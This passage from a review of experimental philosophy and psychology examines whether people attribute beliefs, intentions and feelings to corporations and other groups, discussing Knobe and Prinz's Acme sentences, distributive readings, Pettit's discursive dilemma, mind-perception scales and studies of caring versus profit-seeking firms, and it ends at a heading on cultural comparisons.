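After each continuation, participants rated how strongly the lawyer or firm experienced 15 emotions, including guilt, fear, joy and pride, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). This produced 225 pairs of averages, one for each emotion in each continuation, with each pair containing an average for the lawyer and one for the firm. The two averages in each pair were close to equal, and their correlation across all pairs was 0.97. Participants also judged the events similarly whether they involved the lawyer or the firm, for instance in how sudden they were and who had caused them (a correlation of 0.94). Wu and colleagues had expected larger differences.

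These ratings are much higher than the 1.8 Acme received when Knobe and Prinz asked whether it can feel happy or sad. This may be partly because the firm in the story acts as a guilty person would. Sytsma and Machery's explanation predicts that people will more readily ascribe an emotion to an organization that behaves as if it has that emotion. The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people deny all feelings to agents made up of other agents.

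But the wording of the question probably matters too. Asking how guilty the firm felt assumes that it can feel guilt, so a participant who doubted this could only give low scores throughout or answer as if it could. Participants who read about the firm never had to compare it with a person. Many may also have pictured the partners, who would feel guilty or proud in much the same situations as a single lawyer. Wu and colleagues note that they did not ask about bodily reactions such as turning pale or having a racing heart, which might have separated the firm from the lawyer more clearly. They also did not ask about pain or beliefs, so their results don't show whether people attribute guilt to a firm as readily as beliefs.

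### Which results have held up

Other researchers have reproduced the basic contrast between sentences about Acme's beliefs and sentences about its pains. Besides Sytsma and Machery, Reuter cites Huebner and colleagues (2010), who replicated Knobe and Prinz's results with a similar method and also found significant differences between cultures. The number of participants is not the main worry, because even with only 51 students, a gap of nearly five points between intending to release a product and feeling excruciating pain is far too large to be explained by who happened to take part.

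The choice of sentences is a bigger concern. Knobe and Prinz used five intentional and five phenomenal sentences, and Sytsma and Machery reused all ten, so any peculiarity in the original list carried over into the replication. Ratings of the phenomenal sentences also vary widely. In Sytsma and Machery's study, the sentence about an urge to advertise scored closer to the lowest-scoring intentional sentence, about knowing that Acme can never compete with GenCorp, than to the sentence about pain.

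More recent work supports the part of the contrast that concerns beliefs and intentions. *The Group Knobe Effect revisited* (2022) reports successful replications of two of Michael and Szigeti's experiments on boards that harm or help the environment. It also reports that people's willingness to say that a group knows or believes something depends in a similar way on whether the side effect is good or bad. People therefore do more than tolerate sentences about a group's beliefs, since their judgments about those beliefs change with the circumstances, as their judgments about its intentions do.

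The claim that the word "feeling" lowers a sentence's rating has not held up. Sytsma and Machery found no such effect in their story about the stockbroker, and Arico found none across a dozen sets of sentences. Researchers therefore can't tell from the word whether people take a sentence to be about conscious experience.

The contrast is clearest for pain and weakest for emotions. People rated the sentence about Acme's pain close to the bottom of the scale, though it may sound odd as much because Acme has no body as because of any view about consciousness. Ratings of regret, anger or pride depend heavily on how much the reader knows about the situation. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored as high as many sentences about beliefs, and people who read a full story rated a law firm's guilt about as high as a lawyer's. It is therefore too strong to say that people generally deny emotions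 to companies.

It is also too early to extend the contrast to every state that philosophers call phenomenal. Wyrwa argues that to show people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, researchers would need to test the whole range of these states, including seeing, hearing and smelling, alongside mental states that involve no experience. People would then have to sort them as philosophers do. The sentences about Acme cover pain, joy, depression, an urge and one act of imagination, but not seeing, hearing or smelling.

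## What people mean when they say that a company believes or feels

Ratings of sentences about Acme are evidence of how people think about group minds only if the raters took the sentences to be about Acme itself. Someone who reads "Acme is upset about the court's recent ruling" may think of angry lawyers and worried managers, and can find the sentence natural without crediting the company with any state of mind. A high rating would then show only that people think employees have feelings.

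Low ratings are ambiguous in the same way. A person who finds "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain" weird may think a company cannot be in pain, or may wonder why everyone at Acme would be hurting at once.

### The case for the distributive reading

Phelan and colleagues argue against what they call the discontinuity view, which holds that people ascribe thoughts to corporations, robots and disembodied souls but deny feelings to anything without the right kind of body. The asymmetry in how people describe groups seems to support this view, since a group has no single biological body.

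Phelan and colleagues reply with evidence that people generally read such sentences distributively, as claims about the group's members. If so, someone who accepts that Acme intends to release a product is ascribing an intention to ordinary human beings. Those people have bodies, so the ratings can't support the discontinuity view.

Pronouns provide some evidence of whether people mean a group's members or the group as a unit. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Phelan and colleagues found that people tended to use plural pronouns when they were thinking of the members individually and "it" when they were thinking of the group as a unit. This matches ordinary usage, as in "The orchestra was tired, so they went home" and "The orchestra is a century old, and it owns a concert hall". Pronouns are useful evidence because speakers choose them without much thought, whereas asking people outright whether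 they mean the company or its employees might prompt them to draw a distinction they had never considered.

However, pronouns don't reliably show what a speaker has in mind. English speakers often call a company "they" out of habit ("I rang the bank and they cancelled my card"), and British speakers use plural verbs with words like "committee" and "government". So counting every "they" as a thought about members would probably overstate how often people read sentences distributively. "It" isn't conclusive either, since someone who says that a jury has made up its mind may well be picturing 12 people.

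Michael and Szigeti relied on the pronoun finding when they stopped quoting their board as saying "we". They expected the singular noun "the board" to encourage readers to think of the board as a unit. That may be true, but the finding was about the words people use when they already think of a group in a certain way. It doesn't show that reading a singular noun makes people think that way, and Michael and Szigeti accept that the noun doesn't guarantee it. They also argue that people are particularly likely to think of corporations as units. If they are right, the distributive reading should be less common for sentences about Acme than for those about most other groups.

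The distributive reading also doesn't explain the asymmetry. Employees can be in pain just as they can have intentions. If the sentence about Acme's pain means that people at Acme are in excruciating pain, it describes something possible, and it's not obvious why it should sound so strange.

One possible answer is that, as with the drunken fraternity, people consider only what members do or feel in their role as members. Intending to release a product is part of employees' jobs but having a headache isn't, so few people would say that Acme had a headache even if everyone who worked there did. But employees may well be upset on the company's behalf when it loses in court, which could be why mentioning the ruling made Arico's sentences sound more natural. If this is right, the asymmetry reflects which mental states members have in that role, and isn't evidence of whether people think a company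 could be conscious. The explanation also predicts that people will accept sentences about a group's feelings when the members clearly share those feelings as members, as when a regiment grieves for its dead.

Alternatively, readers may try and fail to imagine the company itself having the feeling. In *Genuinely collective emotions*, Huebner repeats Knobe's comic example, in which the idea of collective happiness brings to mind the Boston Red Sox arranging themselves in the shape of a smile. Huebner guesses that other people can't imagine collective happiness any better. Both explanations predict a low rating for Acme's pain, so we can't tell from the rating which is right.

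### When a group and its members differ

On the distributive reading, a claim about a group is only shorthand for a claim about its members, so people should not accept one and reject the other. Jenkins and colleagues tested this with stories in which a group and its members could have different mental states.

In one study, researchers recruited 116 Yale students and faculty (average age 21) outside a dining hall and paid them to fill in a questionnaire. Each participant read eight short stories and answered one question about each on a scale from 1 ("No") to 7 ("Yes"). Some participants judged whether the group itself had a particular mental state, others whether any of its members had it, and the rest whether each member had it.

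In four of the stories, the members had a mental state that the group might lack. In one, the members of an organization that fights the death penalty discover they are all interested in American history before the Civil War. They set up the Shady Grove Antebellum Historical Society, which has exactly the same members but meets to discuss history. Participants who answered about the group judged whether the society wants to fight the death penalty.

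In the other four stories, the group could have a mental state that no member had. In one, an organization builds a space shuttle with separate teams for the software, the exterior and the fuel, and nobody works on every part. In another, a community association has to choose music for an event. Some members want punk and can't stand classical music, and others want classical and dislike punk, so the association settles on classic rock.

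| Stories | Answers about the group, compared with answers about members | Effect of which question people answered | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members have the state, group may not | Lower | F(2, 114) = 41.2 | 42% |
| Group has the state, members may not | Higher | F(2, 114) = 91.6 | 62% |

The F statistic compares the differences between the three sets of participants with the variation within each set, and chance alone usually produces a value near 1. The 114 in brackets should be slightly lower for a sample of this size, but this hardly matters with effects so large. In the second set of stories, answers about the group were reliably above the midpoint of the scale, so those participants agreed that the group had the mental state, rather than just opposing the idea less than participants who answered about members.

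Jenkins and colleagues rightly regard the second set of stories as the clearest evidence. Someone who reads sentences about groups distributively could also deny that the history society wants to fight the death penalty, because its members don't oppose the death penalty in their role as members. The history society therefore counts only against the crudest distributive reading, on which a group has every attitude that all its members share.

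The classic rock story is harder, but still possible, to explain this way. Michael and Szigeti consider a similar objection to their own experiments, that people can want one thing personally and another as members of a group. A punk fan who dislikes classic rock could still, as a member of the association, prefer it to a long quarrel. Participants might then have based their answer about the members on the members' personal tastes, and their answer about the association on what the members would settle for.

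The word "prefers" is also ambiguous. It can mean liking something or just choosing it, as when customers mark on a form which delivery date they prefer. The association chose classic rock, so participants who agreed that it preferred classic rock may have meant only that it made this choice, which is not obviously a fact about its mind.

The distinction between personal and official attitudes doesn't explain the shuttle story, since no engineer knows how to build the whole shuttle, even in an official role. But "knows how to build a space shuttle" may just mean "can build a space shuttle", and an organization can have that capacity without having a mind. The sentence could also be about what the members know between them. If four friends say "we painted the house together", none of them painted the whole house, and nobody takes the group to be a fifth painter. Such a claim isn't distributive,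 because it isn't true of each member, but it also doesn't ascribe anything to a separate group agent.

The experiment therefore shows that people don't always treat claims about a group as claims about what each member thinks. It is less clear what they ascribe to the group instead. Jenkins and colleagues conclude only that people can attribute "a property of some sort" to the group agent. They also ran a brain imaging experiment, because the questionnaire could not show whether people think about groups and individuals in the same way.

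Another limitation of the design is that no participant answered questions about both the group and its members. This made the purpose of the study harder to guess, but it also means that nobody had to say outright that the association prefers classic rock although none of its members does. Some participants might have been reluctant to make both claims together.

Jenkins and colleagues did not test feelings, which is the main gap in the evidence on the asymmetry. Their stories concerned states such as wanting, preferring and knowing how to do something. To see whether people ascribe feelings to groups in the same way, researchers would need stories in which a group is miserable although every member is content. Such stories are hard to write. A committee whose members have conflicting tastes in music can easily settle on a third choice, but it has no obvious way to become miserable when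 all its members are content.

People may *generally* read sentences about groups distributively, as Phelan and colleagues say, and still *sometimes* ascribe to a group what they deny to its members, as Jenkins and colleagues say. The stories about the shuttle and the music gave readers a clear reason to separate the group from its members. A participant who reads one sentence about Acme has no such reason and may think of the people who work there. So the experiment by Jenkins and colleagues doesn't show that participants in the earlier rating studies were thinking of the company itself.

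### Why "literally true" does not settle the matter

Researchers have also studied what people mean by asking them whether a sentence is figurative, as Arico and colleagues did in the pilot ratings that Malle cites. Huebner also cites unpublished data from Arico and colleagues, but describes a sorting task in which participants classified sentences as figurative, like "Einstein was an egghead", or literal, like "Carpenters build houses". Participants tended to classify both "Some corporations want tax cuts" and "Some millionaires want tax cuts" as literally true.

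The comparison with millionaires suggests that people don't treat wanting as figurative when the subject changes from a person to a company. But Huebner gives no figures, so it's unclear how large the majority was or whether it was the same for both sentences.

Like the ratings, the sorting task leaves open whether people had in mind a desire of the group as a whole or the desires of its members. A statement about a group can be literal and still be distributive, that is, about each member. For example, "The Smith family has brown eyes" is literal, and it means that each of the Smiths has brown eyes.

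The task may not even rule out metonymy. "Einstein was an egghead" is a colourful figure of speech, and anyone who took it literally would be badly confused. "Downing Street is holding a press conference" is so familiar that many people would probably call it literal, although a street can't hold one. If participants compared the sentence about corporations with the one about Einstein, they may have called it literal just because it sounded plain.

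A more informative study would include feelings and ask a follow-up question. Participants could say whether "Some corporations are angry about the new tax" is literal, and then say who is angry. If they called the sentence literal and named the executives, that would support the distributive reading. If they said that the corporation was angry whatever its executives felt, they would be ascribing anger to the corporation itself.

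### Real agents or people in roles

Philosophers also disagree about what would make such sentences true. Philip Pettit argues that group agents are real, not a useful fiction. His main argument, developed partly with Christian List, concerns what happens when a group tries to be consistent. Suppose a board of three agrees to open a plant only if it would be both safe and profitable.

| Director | Would it be safe? | Would it be profitable? | Should the board open it? |
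|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hill | Yes | No | No |
| Stone | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions are not. Most directors think the plant would be safe, and most think it would be profitable, but most oppose opening it. If the board always followed the majority, it would sometimes contradict itself, and nobody could rely on it or reason with it. To avoid this, it might vote only on safety and profit and accept whatever follows. It would then open the plant although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Pettit concludes that a group that reasons consistently must sometimes hold views that most of its members reject. An observer who knew only the directors' opinions about opening the plant would predict the wrong decision.

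Kirk Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, defends the opposite position and proposes to explain what people say about corporate agency without assuming any agent besides the people involved. Ludwig says corporations seem such a good example of independent agents because a company outlasts generations of staff and appears to have goals and beliefs of its own.

The explanation relies on status functions, which things have because people collectively accept that they have them. A banknote is money for this reason. Ludwig says that positions in an institution are status roles, a special kind of status function that a person carries out partly by acting intentionally in that role. A purchasing manager, for example, has to decide to place an order. When Acme buys steel, a person makes the decision, and other people accept that it counts as Acme's.

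An account like Ludwig's can explain the board's decision to open the plant. The directors accepted a rule for reaching decisions, voted under it and treated the result as the board's view. Pettit would reply that the board's judgments form a pattern that makes sense only in light of the board's own record, since the board has to keep each new decision consistent with its earlier ones. They disagree about whether this pattern makes the board an agent in addition to its directors or is just what happens when people follow a rule together.

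The experiments don't settle this. Michael and Szigeti argue that if ordinary people treat groups as agents, philosophers who deny group agency have to explain why so many people are mistaken. But Ludwig can say that the sentence "the association prefers classic rock" is true because of what the members did and accepted, even if speakers don't have this in mind, just as people could truly say that water was boiling before anyone knew about molecules. To challenge this account, an experiment would have to show that people think a company is more than people, roles and rules.

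Even some defenders of group minds avoid arguing directly from cases like the classic rock story. Huebner thinks that some groups have emotional states, but he considers it dubious to argue that a state must belong to the group if no member is in it. He argues instead from how a group processes information. On a modern naval vessel, crew members do most of the navigation without the captain's orders, by producing and passing on information. Huebner argues that the way they coordinate this information can resemble the processes behind an individual's fear closely enough that the ship counts as being in an emotional state.

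Pettit's argument about consistency supports reading a statement as literally about the group only when it ascribes a state like belief or intention. A board needs some way to keep its beliefs consistent because beliefs can contradict one another. Headaches don't raise this problem, and no voting rule could combine three directors' headaches into a headache for the board. A person could therefore accept Pettit's argument and still find it absurd to say that a company is in pain.

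### How the ambiguity misleads hearers

Pettigrew argues that statements about what a group believes can mislead hearers even when the speaker is honest, the statement is true and the hearer responds sensibly. One reason is that the standard for calling something a group's belief can change with the stakes. Suppose 70% of the people involved in the IPCC's reports believe temperatures will rise by no more than 3°C. Pettigrew would tell someone writing a history of the organization that the IPCC believes this, but might want a much larger majority before telling a policymaker the same thing. A policymaker who read the statement in the history could therefore overestimate how much the experts agree.

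Pettigrew compares this with general statements such as "Mosquitos carry the West Nile virus". Research suggests that people accept statements about striking or dangerous traits even when very few members of the group have them, but that people who hear such a statement infer that a large proportion do. A speaker can therefore give a hearer a false belief without saying anything false by the usual standards.

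The ambiguity can affect whether a company's statement counts as a lie. According to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a group believes something when its members have openly expressed their willingness to accept it jointly. Jennifer Lackey objects with an imagined case in which the executives and chief scientists of the tobacco company Philip Morris all know in the early 1960s that cigarette smoke contains carcinogens, but agree to adopt the view that it doesn't. On Gilbert's account, the company would believe that the smoke contained no carcinogens and so would not be lying when it said so, but Lackey thinks it plainly would be lying.

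Pettigrew replies that a company could set up its rules so that, in one sense, it did believe this, but that it would still be liable for the harm. Pettigrew compares the company to a host who, while pouring a guest a drink, gets a text message warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit. The host doesn't open the message to find out which bottle, and the guest falls ill. The host didn't know that the drink was dangerous, but is to blame for not finding out. Even if this reply is right, a newspaper report that Philip Morris believed its smoke contained no carcinogens would badly mislead readers, because most would assume that the company's scientists believed it too.

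The same ambiguity affects average ratings in experiments. If half of the participants think of Acme's employees and the other half think of the company itself, the average combines answers to two different questions. The split may also vary between sentences. For example, more people may think of employees when a sentence mentions a lawsuit than when it mentions a product launch. Two sentences could then get different average ratings because people interpreted "Acme" differently, even if nobody's view of companies had changed.

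## Rating scales and scenarios: how much mind people see in organizations

Ratings of how natural a sentence sounds depend partly on the reader's sense of what is normal English. Many psychologists instead ask people how capable a company is of things such as planning or feeling pain, and average the answers to several such questions. They can then compare the company with a person, a dog or another company on the same scale. This method doesn't show whom participants have in mind when they rate "the company", but some experiments vary the wording in ways that help answer that question.

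### Where the two scales come from

Most of these studies use two scales from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a five-year-old girl, an adult man, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered all 78 possible pairs but only one question. In the survey on pain, for example, people judged whether the girl or a chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain, on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. Eighteen surveys dealt with mental capacities and six with personal judgments, such as which character people liked more. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

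Gray and colleagues averaged each character's scores for each capacity, then calculated how strongly the capacities were correlated. If the characters that scored high on hunger also scored high on fear, for instance, those two capacities were strongly correlated. They then used factor analysis, which summarizes many correlations with a few dimensions, to reduce the 18 capacities to two dimensions, which they named experience and agency. The table gives some of the loadings from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*. A loading measures how closely a capacity follows a dimension, with a maximum of 1.

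| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Desire | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Joy | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

God scored high on agency and low on experience, and later researchers expected companies to show a similar pattern. People thought that characters higher in agency deserved more punishment. People were also more reluctant to harm characters higher in experience.

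Agency and experience only roughly match the distinction between intentional and phenomenal states. Desire, described in the survey as longing or hoping for things, belongs to experience, but Knobe and Prinz counted wanting as an intentional state. Consciousness and joy correlate almost equally with both dimensions. A company's experience score therefore depends a good deal on which capacities researchers ask about.

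The two dimensions also overlap. Characters that scored high on one capacity tended to score high on the others, so a single dimension initially accounted for 88% of the variation and a second for only 8%. Gray and colleagues then used rotation, a standard procedure that redraws the dimensions so that each lines up with its own set of capacities. Squaring and adding the published loadings shows that each redrawn dimension accounts for a little under half of the variation.

 

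Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. They argue that agency and experience may capture how people think various beings differ from one another, and not how people divide up mental life itself. Their four studies found three groups of capacities, related to the body, the heart and the mind (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2017). This matters for companies because people might deny that a company can be hungry but accept that it can be proud, and an average over both capacities would hide the difference.

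Gray and colleagues included no companies or other groups among their characters, but researchers soon applied the scales to organizations. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014) reports four experiments in which people saw companies as able to have intentions but not to feel pain. According to *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*, people generally see organizations as equal to individuals in agency but far below them in experience. Other experiments suggest that this pattern depends on the organization and on how the researcher describes it.

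### Close-knit groups and their members

In 2012 Adam Waytz and Liane Young studied whether people who see a mind in a group see less of one in its members. They asked 24 people to rate 20 groups, including McDonald's, the New York Yankees and all Facebook users, on to what extent the group had a mind of its own, to what extent its average member did, and how cohesive the group was. Cohesiveness in this sense is close to what psychologists call entitativity.

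The more mind people saw in a group, the less they saw in its members, with a correlation of −0.60 across the 20 groups. People rated more cohesive groups as having more mind (a correlation of 0.87) and their members as having less (−0.78). A second study, with 18 people and 20 different groups, found a slightly stronger negative correlation between ratings of the group's mind and the members' minds (−0.71).

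Real groups differ in more than cohesion, so Waytz and Young next varied the descriptions of 12 student clubs. Some of the 62 participants read that a drama club's members came from around the world and lived all over the city, while others read that they were all seniors from Ypsilanti, Michigan, who shared a house. In another experiment, 25 people watched animated fish that either swam together or moved without coordination. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

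| Mind ascribed to | Cohesive | Not cohesive |
|---|---|---|
| Student club | 4.48 | 3.15 |
| Average club member | 5.43 | 6.05 |
| Group of fish | 4.72 | 3.36 |
| Average fish | 2.52 | 5.16 |

One explanation Waytz and Young consider is an "economy of mind", in which people can attribute only a limited amount of mind. The figures for the clubs don't fit a strict version of this idea, since cohesion raised the club's rating by about twice as much as it lowered the members'. Even for the most cohesive clubs, people saw more mind in the members than in the club.

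The wording may explain part of the trade-off. To have "a mind of one's own" usually means to think independently, and a student who lives and performs with the rest of the club may well do less of that while being just as able to think. Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues (2013) avoided the phrase in *Lost in the crowd* by asking about beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence. They showed 157 commuters in Boston a picture of a sea creature with four others. On a scale from 0 to 4, the creature's mind was rated 1.47 on average when the others were of its own species and 1.91 when they were of another. So people do seem to see less mind in an individual who belongs to a uniform group, though not much less.

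Neither study separates thoughts from feelings. Waytz and Young defined a mind as the capacity to plan, intend and think for oneself, which covers only agency, while Morewedge and colleagues averaged consciousness and intelligence. In *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the test with both scales. They gave 117 students in Tokyo descriptions of a university club and a food manufacturer. Half of the students read that both groups were close-knit, and the other half read that both were loose. In the close-knit company, departments cooperated and staff reported their progress at meetings. In the loose one, departments worked separately and staff knew little about one another's work.

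The students rated 22 mental capacities from 1 to 5, first for the group and then for its members. The table gives the average ratings and partial eta squared, which measures how much the ratings depended on whether the group was close-knit.

| Rated | Agency, close-knit | Agency, loose | Effect | Experience, close-knit | Experience, loose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club | 3.54 | 2.40 | 0.51 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 0.16 |
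| Club members | 3.36 | 3.88 | 0.18 | 3.60 | 3.74 | 0.01 |
| Company | 3.85 | 2.62 | 0.48 | 3.18 | 2.65 | 0.15 |
| Company members | 3.43 | 3.64 | 0.03 | 3.59 | 3.58 | 0.00 |

The trade-off appeared only for agency, and for the company's members it could have been due to chance (p = 0.068). Students thought members of a close-knit group could feel just as much as members of a loose one. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that one agent is enough to explain an action, so people who credit a company with a decision give its staff less credit for it. A recession, by contrast, can hurt the company and every one of its workers.

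The asymmetry between thoughts and feelings also appeared only in the close-knit groups. The close-knit company scored clearly higher on agency than on experience, but the loose company's two scores were almost the same. Tanibe and colleagues don't report a test of this difference. It may have arisen because the students were judging the loose company's management as much as its mind, since a company whose departments never talk to each other will plan badly.

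Even the close-knit groups scored only slightly above the midpoint of 3 on experience. As Tanibe and colleagues acknowledge, the students neither clearly accepted nor clearly denied that these groups could feel. The ratings of groups divided into agency and experience, as Gray and colleagues would predict. But pain was the only bodily item on the final experience scale, so the study could hardly have found a separate bodily dimension.

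### A company of people, or people in a company

If people took "the company" simply as a name for its staff, they should rate the company and the people in it the same way. *The Paradox of Group Mind* (Cooley, Payne and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a small accounting firm in New York. Some of the 249 participants rated "an accounting company comprised of 15 people", others rated "15 people who compose the accounting company", and the rest rated one person from the firm. *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging* (Garinther, 2021) repeated the experiment with 541 students. Both studies used four questions for each dimension and a scale from −10 to 10.

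| Who participants rated | Experience, Cooley and colleagues | Experience, Garinther | Agency, Cooley and colleagues | Agency, Garinther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company of 15 people | 2.67 | 3.22 | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| The 15 people in the company | 7.53 | 5.97 | 6.41 | 6.61 |
| One person | 6.56 | 5.07 | 6.59 | 5.73 |
| Effect of wording (partial eta squared) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Participants rated the company's capacity for feelings such as hunger and fear lower than that of the 15 accountants, so they did not all treat the company as simply 15 accountants. This counts against the view that people always read statements about groups distributively. Some participants may still have done so. In the original experiment, ratings of experience varied more for the company (standard deviation 5.6) than for the 15 people (3.1), as one would expect if some participants thought of the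 staff and others of the firm.

The wording mattered more for experience than for agency in both experiments, though the difference was much smaller in Garinther's. A company of accountants can plan in much the same sense as the accountants can, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for the company to be hungry.

Cooley and colleagues also told 242 people about a successful man, company or set of 20 employees ruined by hackers. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the company's capacity for "experiencing pain and suffering" at 76, compared with 89 for the employees and 91 for the man. Sympathy followed the same pattern. Only the description of the employees included the number of people, which could have made the victims easier to picture. But when Garinther repeated the experiment with 621 students, adding "comprised of 20 employees" to the description of the company made no reliable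 difference.

The effect of wording was much weaker for refugees. On the scale from −10 to 10, Garinther's students rated the experience of "a group comprised of 15 refugees" at 6.8 and that of "15 refugees who compose a group" at 7.4, and overall the wording had no reliable effect. Perhaps most readers see a group of refugees as simply its members, but see a company as also an employer and a legal entity. If so, people distinguish between a group and its members mainly when the group is an organization.

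In another experiment by Cooley and colleagues, 177 people rated either a group or an individual from 0 to 100 for each of 19 categories, such as dogs, babies, Canadians and accountants. Groups averaged 59 for experience and 55 for agency, and individuals about 77 and 65. Groups therefore fell further behind individuals in experience than in agency, as predicted. Researchers can easily confuse this result with the claim that people see less experience than agency in groups. Here, groups scored slightly higher on experience than on agency, the reverse of the pattern in the sentence ratings. This is probably because only five of the categories were companies, and few people would rate a group of dogs higher on planning than on hunger.

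### Organizations that seem to have feelings

In 2023 Simone Tang and Kurt Gray argued that earlier researchers had drawn general conclusions from an unusual kind of organization, the for-profit corporation. The first of their four studies found that past research often used such corporations. On their account, people judge an organization's mind by its members and its goals, and a corporation's business professionals and its aim of competing in a market both suggest planning and calculation.

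In the next two studies, Tang and Gray varied the members and goals of the organizations they described. Magnus-Sharpe (2023), in *What happens when we assign human qualities to companies?*, quotes Tang's description of a dollar store whose employees readily express their emotions and aim to make customers feel cared for. In a contrasting description, the employees are strategic and aim to complete tasks efficiently. When both the members and the goals involved feelings, participants rated the organization's capacity for experience as high as a person's. The fourth study dealt with how people respond to an organization's apologies.

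Liking for a kinder shop can't fully explain these results, because Tang and Gray found that anger also made an organization seem able to feel. Participants typically thought that the organizations with feelings were less effective at achieving success and efficiency, according to Fast Company's *People think companies have minds and feelings*. In *Non-profits are seen as warm and for-profits as competent*, Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010) found that consumers see nonprofits as warmer but less competent than for-profit firms.

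The distributive reading is harder to rule out. Participants who read that a shop's employees are emotional and then rate the shop's emotions may only be reporting what they read about the employees. Quintelier (2022), in *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too*, offers better evidence because participants read about the firm's aims and conduct, and some also rated the employees. In four of the five experiments, a grocery chain called Alpha put either its stakeholders' welfare or its financial performance first. The first version invested in relationships with suppliers and trained its staff, while the second switched to the cheapest supplier and replaced staff who lacked new skills. The fifth experiment used a mock website for a supermarket called Loco.

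In the table, each pair of averages gives the caring firm first and the profit-seeking firm second, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Firm's experience | Firm's agency | Employees' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 4.94, 3.05 | 4.80, 4.61 | Not asked |
| 2 | 89 | 4.14, 3.06 | 4.74, 4.85 | Not asked |
| 3 | 51 | 4.83, 3.72 | 5.26, 4.88 | 5.35, 4.99 |
| 4 | 164 | 4.81, 3.96 | 5.01, 4.81 | 5.30, 4.82 |
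| 5 | 185 | 5.08, 3.62 | 5.25, 4.87 | 5.57, 4.75 |

Participants rated the profit-seeking firms much higher on agency than on experience, which is the usual pattern. For the caring firms the gap was small, and in the first experiment it disappeared. The effect on ratings of the firm's experience was much larger in the first experiment (partial eta squared = 0.41) than in the second (0.08), where the descriptions no longer said what the firm would sacrifice for its aims.

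The employees' ratings rose too, but by less than the firm's. In the third experiment, for example, the caring firm scored 1.1 points higher on experience than the profit-seeking one, while its employees scored only 0.4 points higher. Participants therefore don't seem to have been thinking of the employees when they rated the firm, though they may have been thinking of its managers or founders, whom Quintelier didn't ask about.

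Some of the wording probably raised the caring firms' ratings. One question was whether the firm has "consciousness", and a participant could agree because the firm seemed socially conscious. That can't explain the whole result, since answers to the emotion question alone averaged 4.7 and 2.7 in the first experiment. The caring version of Loco's website also said that the supermarket "has a heart for food", which comes close to saying that it has feelings.

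Tang and Gray's criticism of earlier research therefore seems sound, at least for feelings in general. Quintelier asked only about feelings, emotions and consciousness, so the results don't show that people would say a caring grocer can have a headache.

### One emotion or a general capacity

Wu and colleagues' comparison of a lawyer with a law firm goes further, since the firm was ruthless and still received nearly the same emotion ratings as the lawyer. The correlation of 0.97 alone would not show this, because it would be just as high if the firm had scored a point lower on every emotion. It is also high partly because a story about guilt suggests guilt and not joy.

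The emotion ratings also grouped in the same way for the lawyer and the firm. Wu and colleagues found three main patterns, which together accounted for 74% of the variation in each case. Joy, pride, gratitude, hope and excitement went together, as did fury and jealousy, and guilt and shame. For example, people who thought the firm felt guilty also tended to think it felt ashamed, just as they did with the lawyer. Each pattern for the firm matched the lawyer's with a score of at least 0.99 on a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical patterns.

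Wu and colleagues then examined whether participants linked emotions to events differently for the firm, for instance by connecting guilt more strongly with a need to respond at once. They list six of 225 such comparisons as statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 11 at the usual threshold, so these six deserve little weight.

The similarity could come from participants picturing the firm's lawyers, which is especially easy because those lawyers do the same job as the individual in the other version. The results might have been different for a steelmaker or a supermarket, or for questions about bodily feelings. Wu and colleagues also call for a wider range of agents and situations.

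Ratings also depend on whether the question is about a particular feeling or the general capacity to feel. Suppose a participant reads the story about the charity that had to close and is asked how guilty the law firm feels. She considers what the firm did and answers 6 out of 7. But she answers 2 when asked how capable the firm is of feeling emotions, because she is now considering what a law firm is.

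Her two answers are consistent, because only the first question presupposes that the firm has emotions. Similarly, a parent reading a picture book can say that the teapot is very cross without believing that teapots have feelings. But a researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that people see the firm as nearly as emotional as a person, while one who asked only the second would conclude that they see it as hardly emotional at all.

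Asking for a comparison could change the answer again. If the survey by Gray and colleagues had included Hart and Lowe, the same participant might well have judged a frog more capable of fear than the firm, even though she could still give the firm 6 out of 7 for fear in a story about a lawsuit that threatens to ruin it.

Acme's low score when Knobe and Prinz asked whether it can feel happy or sad is therefore compatible with the law firm's high scores for guilt. Cooley and colleagues combined the two methods by having participants read a story about a bankrupt company and then rate its general capacity for pain and suffering, for which it scored 76 out of 100. This suggests that a story can raise even general ratings, but the experiment had no version without a story. To separate the effect of the story from the effect of the question, researchers would need to ask about both guilt and the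 general capacity for emotion, with and without a story, for the same firm.

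## Comparisons between cultures

Most experiments on whether people ascribe minds to companies used American participants. If Americans deny feelings to companies because of how people in general recognize minds, people elsewhere should do the same. But if Americans have learned to think of individuals as the only real agents, people from other cultures might answer differently. Psychologists found signs of such a difference in judgments of responsibility some years before anyone compared how people in different cultures ascribe beliefs and feelings to corporations.

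### Blaming the trader or the bank

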